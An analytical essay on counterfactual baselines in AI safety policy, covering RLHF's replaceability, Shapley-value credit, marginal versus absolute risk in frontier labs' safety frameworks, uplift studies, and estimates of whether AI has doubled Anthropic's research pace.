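The best-known example in this argument is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, and its competitors use it too. Critics say that it turned language models into a product people wanted, which attracted investment and brought more powerful AI closer. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF as alignment research from 2017 to 2020 and defended that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

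Christiano's defence depends largely on when others would have developed RLHF. He thinks it made little commercial difference when he worked on it, because training a model to imitate human-written answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it by the time it did matter. A commenter on his post named John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as someone who would probably have developed it instead. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, and the commenter thought he would have turned to language models after GPT-3 with or without RLHF. The commenter also thought that if nobody had adopted RLHF, it would have been because some cruder technique worked just as well.

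This is better evidence of replaceability than most, since Christiano identifies the people who would have done the work and explains why. But Schulman was Christiano's colleague at OpenAI. The argument is convincing if we imagine removing one research project, but less convincing if we imagine OpenAI without any safety researchers, because Schulman might then have had different ideas and different people to work with. Some critics suspect that OpenAI would not exist if people had not been worried about AI. Christiano and these critics could both be right, since his claim is about one project and theirs is about the whole movement.

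The critics also have to assume that ChatGPT owed its success to RLHF and that its success changed how much people invested. Commenters on Christiano's post disputed both. One argued that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their models were much weaker. Another found it plausible that $10 billion of investment had followed from ChatGPT. Somebody in the thread guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make the $10 billion 2–5% of the total. Even that share overstates the effect if a rival chatbot would have attracted the money a year later.

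The same baseline should apply to both the benefits and the harm. Suppose that RLHF became commercially important at the end of 2022. If others would have developed it by the end of 2020, Christiano's group gave safety researchers a head start of about three years and didn't make any product arrive earlier. If others would have needed until the end of 2024, the head start was about seven years, but products also arrived up to two years early. A defender of RLHF who claims that ChatGPT would have come out on the same day without the early work therefore can't also credit that work with making ChatGPT safer, and has to find the benefit in what safety researchers learned in the meantime.

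Without the early work on RLHF, a short delay seems more likely than a long one, because by 2020 OpenAI had a strong language model, experts in reinforcement learning and a commercial reason to combine them. If so, that work probably did less harm than its critics fear and less good than the wide use of RLHF suggests.

### How should several contributors share the credit?

If Christiano's group and Schulman's team would each have developed RLHF without the other, neither has any counterfactual impact on whether the method exists, even though somebody developed it. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. The opposite problem arises when two groups are both necessary, because each can claim credit for the whole result.

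The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids both problems. If the parties join a project one at a time, each improves the result by some amount when it joins. A party's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all the possible orders of joining.

Suppose groups A and B produce a safety standard worth 100 units. If both groups are necessary, A adds nothing when it joins first, because B is still missing, and 100 when it joins second. If either group would have been enough, A adds 100 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second. Averaged over the two orders, A's contribution is 50 in both cases.

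| | Both groups necessary | Either group sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact of each group | 100 | 0 |
| Sum of the two counterfactual impacts | 200 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each group | 50 | 50 |
| Sum of the two Shapley values | 100 | 100 |
| Loss if a funder closes A and B carries on | 100 | 0 |

Nuño Sempere, who also estimated the AI safety field's cost per unit of risk reduced, has argued for using Shapley values instead of counterfactual impact. Shapley values always add up to the total that the parties achieved, so nobody counts the same success twice. Double counting is a real danger in AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation company Apollo Research, says that Apollo would not exist without MATS and that philanthropic funding made the attempt possible. MATS and the funders could each claim all of Apollo's impact, and a donor who added the two claims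 together would count that impact twice.

Now suppose that MATS was necessary but that either of two funders could have paid. Of the six orders in which the three parties can join, MATS completes the project in four and each funder in one, so MATS gets two thirds of the credit and each funder gets a sixth. Under counterfactual impact, MATS would get all the credit and the funders none, although Apollo could not have started without money.

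Sempere also argues that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can do worse as a group. Suppose five organisations run a joint project worth 10 units, which fails if any of them leaves. Each could instead run its own project worth 3. Each organisation's counterfactual impact is 10 if it stays and only 3 if it leaves, so all five stay and produce 10 units, though separately they would have produced 15. Each organisation's Shapley value in the joint project is only 2, so comparing Shapley values would correctly lead them to split up.

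The objection is that someone making a decision needs to know what it will change. If one organisation leaves the joint project because its Shapley value is 2, and the other four carry on with a project that can no longer succeed, the total falls from 10 to 3. Leaving is right only if the others will leave too. The same problem arises in funding, as the last row of the table shows. Closing A loses 100 units in one case and none in the other, but A's Shapley value is 50 in both. A funder deciding whether to renew A's grant should therefore use the marginal effect, given what B will do. Shapley values are more useful for dividing a prize, or for planning by funders who can agree on a joint strategy.

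Shapley values still depend on counterfactual baselines, because an analyst has to estimate what every possible combination of parties would have achieved. Three parties have 8 combinations, and ten have 1,024. The analyst must also decide who counts as a party. If A writes a standard worth 100 units, and B would have written it if A had not, then including B gives it half the credit for work it did not do. Leaving B out gives A all 100 units and ignores that B could have done the work.

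## What do AI companies compare a new model's risk with?

Companies can also use replaceability to argue for taking a risk. A company that has built a dangerous model may reason that anyone who wanted to misuse it could use a competitor's model instead, so releasing it would do little extra harm. Companies differ in how far their safety frameworks allow this argument.

Absolute risk is the total risk that a model poses after safeguards, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk that the model adds to that from other available systems. Suppose a new model would create a 2.5% chance of catastrophe if it were the only capable model. Other companies' models already create a 3% chance, and releasing the new one would raise this to 3.2%. The new model's absolute risk is 2.5%, but its marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. A company that refuses to release models above a 1% risk limit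 would hold this one back if the limit applied to absolute risk, but release it if the limit applied to marginal risk.

Marginal risk is a counterfactual impact, so it is the right quantity for predicting what one release will change. But it depends on what competitors would otherwise do, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to assume that they would release equally dangerous models anyway.

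### How Anthropic's exception for competitors grew

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) measured the danger of misuse against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. This baseline could change, so Anthropic could later put a model in a lower danger class if defences against biological attacks improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline because it feared a "race to the bottom" in which each company would use the others' carelessness to excuse its own.

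According to GovAI, Anthropic allowed itself one exception. It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would then have taken the risk because its models might prevent a catastrophe, rather than because they would add little to the risk of one.

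The second version had a much broader exception. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company might lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent safeguards had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds and so posed a serious risk to the world. The exception no longer required a malicious developer or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic also now argued that its own "incremental increase in risk" would be small. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

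The increase could be large, although Anthropic assumed it would be small. If only the other developer's staff can use the model that passed the threshold, attackers cannot, and Anthropic's release could create most of the risk of misuse.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped Anthropic's implied promise to pause and split its safeguards into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, including its current protections against its models helping amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone. Protecting models from theft by hostile states now appears only on the second list. GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

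*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as its current policy on 2 December 2026, defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's own systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic must also assess absolute risk in the reports it publishes every three to six months, and acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own contribution is limited. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report, and Anthropic must disclose more about its reasoning.

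A company doesn't need to argue that a model adds little marginal risk while the absolute risk is low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low.

Version 3.4 also contains three promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
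|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' safeguards, and to delay as needed until it does |
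| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a November filing that it had met this threshold, but based this on the models it expects to build. The first two promises could therefore matter soon.

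Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely case. The promises would not require Anthropic to delay if four of its competitors had excellent safeguards and a fifth had none, or if it could not find out what its competitors were doing. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in situations the promises do not cover, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

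### How five developers can each add nothing

Suppose five companies each have a model that could help terrorists carry out a devastating attack. There is a 10% chance that someone will do so if at least one of the models is available, and no chance if none is. Each company compares the world with its own model to a world with only the other four. The risk is 10% in both, so each company correctly reports a marginal risk of zero. Yet the five companies together have created all of the risk. (Shapley values would assign two percentage points to each, but withdrawing any one model would still change nothing.)

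This happens because the models are substitutes, and an attacker needs only one of them. It does not happen when each company has a separate chance of losing control of its own model. If five companies have equal and independent chances of losing control, and the combined risk is 10%, each company adds about 1.9 percentage points to the risk from the other four, and the five contributions total about 9.6 points. A company can therefore be right that its model adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse, even if the model adds a good deal to the risk that some company loses control.

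The results also depend on the order of release. The first of the five companies has no existing model to compare its own with, so it has to predict that the others will follow. If the 10% risk builds up evenly over a year and the next company would have been ready in six months, releasing first adds about five percentage points to the risk.

Because Anthropic's definition includes the word "unavoidably", its baseline should exclude the risk from any competitor that would release its model only to keep up with Anthropic, since Anthropic could avoid that risk by holding back. Suppose that when one of the five companies holds back, each of the others has a 30% chance of doing the same. If they decide independently, all four hold back less than 1% of the time, and the first company's marginal risk is about 0.08 percentage points. If they decide together, perhaps because one company's restraint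 makes an agreement possible, all four hold back 30% of the time and the marginal risk is 3 points. So a company may have real influence over each competitor and still be right that its release adds almost no risk, unless it can influence all of them at once.

Anthropic has set no standard of proof for "unavoidably". It has to describe what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, but this information does not show what those competitors would do if Anthropic stopped.

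### Should a careful company pause alone?

Anthropic justified dropping the implied promise by arguing that AI risk is a collective action problem. It said that if one developer paused while the rest carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

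Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the old policy might soon have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed thieves, which it could not have done in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He expected that some companies close behind would have treated a lone pause as an opportunity. He also expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, pausing to raise the alarm would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He accepts that a lone pause might one day be right, but doubts that anyone can specify the circumstances in advance.

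The evidence of danger was also less clear than Anthropic had hoped. It had planned to use the evidence from each threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A pause based on such evidence would persuade fewer people than one based on a clear demonstration of danger.

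In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment.

They also observe that Anthropic has lowered the starting point for future safeguards. Under the old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic knows little about its competitors, because it will then keep its starting safeguards. This will probably happen often, since AI companies reveal little about their unreleased models.

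On balance, though, GovAI's researchers came to support the change. They had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, in which case dropping the promise changed less than it seemed to. The old exception also gave Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't, because that argument would have let it avoid a pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic still has this incentive, since it may use a marginal-risk argument to justify a release. But Anthropic must now also state the absolute risk and persuade the board and the trust.

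The dispute was still going on in October. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Both sides rely on a counterfactual that they can't observe. Anthropic's defenders have to assume that after a lone pause, competitors would carry on at almost the same speed with worse safeguards, and governments would not step in. Its critics can assume either that a pause would have influenced other companies or governments, or that the promise made Anthropic more careful even if it was never going to pause. Karnofsky's account partly supports the second view. He believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks,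 which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. But he thinks this worked because the target was achievable, and that the later targets were not.

The two sides need only disagree about how likely a pause is to make governments act. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if everyone carries on, 21% if Anthropic pauses and nobody follows, and 10% if its pause leads governments to slow everyone down. Pausing then reduces the expected risk if the chance that governments act is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Someone who puts that chance at 5% should oppose the pause, and someone who puts it at 15% should support it.

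### What other companies and the EU compare with

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has an exception much like the one in the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were, because a competitor that is only on track to release such a model does not count. But the last condition still ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer. OpenAI may drop this exception when it rewrites the framework.

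Google DeepMind made its commitments conditional a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said that some safeguards have much less social value unless developers adopt them widely, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Protection against theft is one example, because a thief who fails to steal one company's model can try another's.

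Meta includes the comparison in its definition of danger. Under its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, a model reaches the "critical" level if it would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. On a strict reading, none of the five models in the earlier example would reach this level, because an attacker could use any of the other four. Meta would apply its strictest rules to the first dangerous model but possibly not to the second.

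The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets a company that signs it reduce some of its testing if it shows that a new model is at least as safe as a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences. The company must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and that model must either have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. A careless competitor's latest release therefore doesn't automatically qualify. The rule is weaker for older models, which don't need a full assessment, but a company cannot use one that it has good reason to think unsafe.

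### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline uses the tools available at one date, while a moving baseline changes as new tools become available. Suppose that each new model adds 2% to the capability for harm of the model before it. A company that compares its model with the previous one will always find a 2% increase, which sounds harmless. After 20 releases, however, the capability is 49% higher than it was at the start (1.02^20 ≈ 1.49). Five companies that each release four models a year would make those 20 releases in one year.

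The companies would never sound the alarm if they required a 5% increase over the latest available model, but they would sound it at the twelfth release if they required a 25% increase over the original model.

Anthropic uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which it rewrote in May 2026. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. In a footnote to "otherwise", Anthropic gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, once any available model could replace the specialist, teams would no longer have to recruit one, so no later model could cross the threshold, however dangerous it was. In version 3.0, the threshold was whether a model could significantly help such teams, and Anthropic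 did not specify what the help was measured against.

A single policy can use both types of baseline. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic judged whether a model was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards by comparing it with the online resources of 2023. But it tested those safeguards by asking whether attackers could get information that greatly helped them "relative to other available tools". As other tools improved, the same leaked information would count for less, so the same safeguards would pass the test more easily.

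| Policy | What it compares a model with | Type of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Search engines and textbooks | Moving, but excludes other companies' language models |
| Anthropic, 2025, danger threshold | Online resources of 2023 | Fixed |
| Anthropic, 2025, test of safeguards | Other available tools | Moving |
| Anthropic, 2026, novel weapons | For example, a world with only the best models of 2023 | Fixed |
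| OpenAI, 2025, biological and chemical risk | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed |
| Meta, 2025, "critical" level | Anything else that would make the attack possible | Moving |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | A model that qualifies as a safe reference | Moves only when another model qualifies |

A fixed baseline is better for judging how much danger AI has created since a given date, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for choosing 2023. But the 2023 baseline, like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, does not show what withholding a particular model would change. It also becomes less informative over time, because once every new model is far above the 2023 level, passing the threshold no longer distinguishes a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

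### Releasing a model's weights

The choice of baseline matters even more when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the company can't take it back.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that critics of open models should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open model adds to what already exists. To measure it, an analyst must first establish how easily people could do the same harm with existing technology, such as web search or closed models, and how well existing defences work. They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk. This was a fair criticism of the evidence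 at the time, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The models were also far weaker than today's.

OpenAI used both absolute and marginal comparisons before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. To imitate a determined attacker, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. Compared with existing open models, it was perhaps slightly more capable in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier.

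The comparison with o3 supports the release better, because it ties the model to a level of danger that OpenAI had defined beforehand. The comparison with other open models would have permitted the release even if all of them had been very dangerous. Nobody can recall published weights, so each open release permanently raises the baseline for the next. A series of companies could each raise it by 2%.

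### Who is in the control group?

Companies and researchers use uplift studies to measure how much a model helps potential attackers. They give one group access to the model, give a control group something else, and compare how well the two groups do on a task. The difference is the uplift. The counterfactual baseline is whatever the control group may use, so the same model can show a large uplift against one baseline and a small one against another.

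Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Graders scored plans that participants drafted for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Opus 4 therefore raised scores about 2.5-fold compared with the internet alone, but only 1.5-fold compared with Sonnet 4. The groups were small, so both ratios are uncertain. A company should use the first ratio to estimate how much danger its model adds to a world without AI, and the second to decide whether to withhold Opus 4 when Sonnet 4 is already available.

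A larger trial tested laboratory work instead of written plans. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

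This result is reassuring about mid-2025 models used by novices, but the interval includes the possibility that AI more than doubled their chances. The study also measured uplift over internet access alone. A control group with 2024 models would probably have done at least as well as one without any, so the measured uplift would have been even smaller. A company could truthfully report that smaller figure and give readers the impression that AI as a whole had added almost nothing.

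The best design would have three groups, one with the new model, one with older models and one with no AI. The researchers could then report both the marginal uplift and the total uplift. But each group would have fewer people, which is a serious problem when only nine out of 153 finish the tasks.

Even a comparison group without AI is becoming hard to arrange. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and websites contain much AI-generated text, so an "internet only" group in 2026 differs from one in 2023. Researchers who want the older baseline have to block these answers or restrict participants to archived pages. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that its comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice.

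Trials are also slow. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that by the time a laboratory study finishes, more powerful models are already available. Hong and colleagues' participants worked between June and August 2025, and the results came out the following February. A company that relied on those results to justify releasing a new model would have to assume that it helps novices no more than earlier models did.

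## How is it decided whether AI has doubled the pace of AI research?

One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy depends on whether AI has doubled the pace at which AI improves. Anthropic can measure, at least roughly, how fast its models are improving, but it has to estimate the counterfactual baseline, which is how fast they would have improved without AI's help. Researchers running an uplift study can observe a baseline by giving some people an AI model and others none, but nobody can run a second Anthropic whose staff work without Claude, the company's own AI model.

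### Three versions of the threshold

In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. This fixed baseline was easy to state, but a company might double the 2018–2024 pace simply by hiring more people or buying more chips.

In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the historical pace with a counterfactual one. Progress now had to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and automation had to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. A model would now also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

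Version 3.4, from July, made the test of pace harder to meet. Anthropic now requires progress to be double the expected rate and also double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant AI help. The wording can change the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose progress averaged 10 units a year in 2018–2024, the fastest sustained rate without AI was 12, Anthropic would expect 8 this year without AI, and the actual figure is 18. Progress would then be more than double the rate expected without AI, but less than double either the 2018–2024 average or the fastest sustained rate.

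| Version | Pace required | Is 18 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | 2 × 10 = 20 | No |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | 2 × 8 = 16 | Yes |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 × 8 = 16 and 2 × 12 = 24 | No |

Anthropic explained that it was thinking of a case in which progress is steady or slowing, but still far faster than it would be without AI. If good ideas are getting harder to find, AI might only keep research moving at its old speed. Anthropic does not want to count this, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This is sensible for a warning threshold, but it means that AI could have an enormous counterfactual impact on research without Anthropic meeting this part of the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

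### Why double the pace means 81-fold

Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient at using it, which together are worth a 9-fold increase in compute. A company progressing at double the normal rate would therefore achieve a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain in one year, rather than the 18-fold gain that comes from doubling 9.

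An 18-fold gain would fall far short of doubling the pace. The speed-up is the logarithm of the actual gain divided by the logarithm of the baseline gain, so an 18-fold gain against a 9-fold baseline is a speed-up of only about 1.3. The verdict is sensitive to the baseline. If the company would have achieved a 12-fold gain without AI, an 81-fold gain is a speed-up of 1.8, which does not meet the threshold. With a 6-fold baseline, the same gain is a speed-up of 2.5.

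### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the company just below the threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the speed-up of 2025, although it thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

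METR read the private version of the report, which expressed less certainty than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speed-up of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

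In its review of the August report, METR concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the error in any of these estimates, so no measurement could have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

METR published the review on 5 November together with the results of a longer investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks going through Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR takes no payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast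 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about a question on which METR was very uncertain.

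Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in the first version of its filing, on 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it amended the filing to add that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

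One day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document describing the model's abilities and risks) that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's concerns a single model, while the other concerns the company's direction. Under version 3.4, Anthropic may count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes.

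Allowing this is reasonable because by the time faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is already finished, and a company that waited for the scores would act too late. But such a verdict requires comparing a forecast with a counterfactual, and outsiders can observe neither. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it stopped METR from publishing material that included its forecasts.

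### How the answer moves

METR's public estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives most of the figures below. The 1.7 figure comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

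| What goes into the estimate | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including recent unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index before those unreleased models were added | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Alternative methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The last row is the most troubling. An analyst building such an index has to decide how much harder one task is than another, which determines whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. Different assumptions about difficulty produce speed-ups from 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. The 95% interval in the first row does not include the uncertainty from this choice.

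A different measure might also give a different answer. In their METR analysis of OpenAI's published figures, Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, but few people would conclude that the company's research as a whole had sped up sevenfold.

The estimate also depends on the reference period. Brinsa notes that Anthropic made relatively slow progress for a while before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. METR compared the recent pace with an average over 19 months, whereas version 3.4 requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace without AI was 20% faster than METR's average, a measured speed-up of 1.9 falls to 1.6.

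The faster pace of 2025 probably doesn't count as the fastest rate without significant AI help, which is the rate Anthropic would have to double. Even if factors other than AI caused the speed-up, as Anthropic believes, the faster pace would have to have lasted for three generations of models before AI's contribution became significant, though Anthropic decides when that was.

The final step is to decide how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster. METR confidently ruled this out for training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One told METR that AI had led people to try many more ideas, because each used to take a day or two to implement,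 while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Suppose METR is right that the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and that AI is responsible for 80% of the rise. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI has made progress 2/1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. If AI's share were 50%, it would be 1.3 times as fast. Read strictly, version 3.4 requires this comparison, so on METR's central figures Anthropic has not yet observed a doubling. With an 80% share, AI would have doubled the pace only once the overall pace reached about 2.7 times the old one.

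But Anthropic may not intend the strict reading. It separately requires that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, which would be redundant if the baseline already included every other cause. If "the rate we'd expect" means roughly the old trend, METR's estimate is at the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) took METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

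### How much faster must the researchers be?

Cotra also argues that for the overall pace of progress to double, the people doing the research must speed up by far more than a factor of two.

First, progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each normally improve 3-fold a year, which gives 9-fold progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress, or 81-fold, in one year. Compute still contributes a factor of 3, so algorithms must contribute 27, which is three normal years of improvement in one. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds of progress instead of half, they have to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

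Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × experimental compute).

This is a simple case of a Cobb-Douglas model. If experimental compute stays on its old path, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

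Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI, growth in staff and compute made up for the loss of easy ideas. Now AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the new pace, so the speed-up needed after several months of fast progress is larger than it was at the start. Cotra suggests about 10 times, and stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. A speed-up of 10 times would be as if each researcher could do ten days of work in one day. That is worth more than ten times as many staff, because large teams are hard to coordinate.

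The second step matters most. If labour has weight *a* in the model and experimental compute has weight 1 − *a*, the labour speed-up is the algorithmic speed-up raised to the power 1/*a*.

| Weight of labour | Labour speed-up if algorithms improve 2 times as fast | If they improve 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The model also assumes that more labour can always make up for limited compute. If researchers had to wait for the same number of long training runs however fast they worked, no speed-up of their labour would be enough to double the pace of research. But AI might help them get more from each experiment, for instance by finding mistakes before a run starts, in which case they would need less extra labour than Cotra calculates.

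Anthropic's staff said in informal polls in October that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, and Cotra finds that this fits the estimate surprisingly well. The arithmetic supports this, since a 12-fold labour speed-up makes algorithmic progress about 3.5 times as fast. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, overall progress becomes about 2.2 times as fast, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. But staff voted by adding emoji to a message, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

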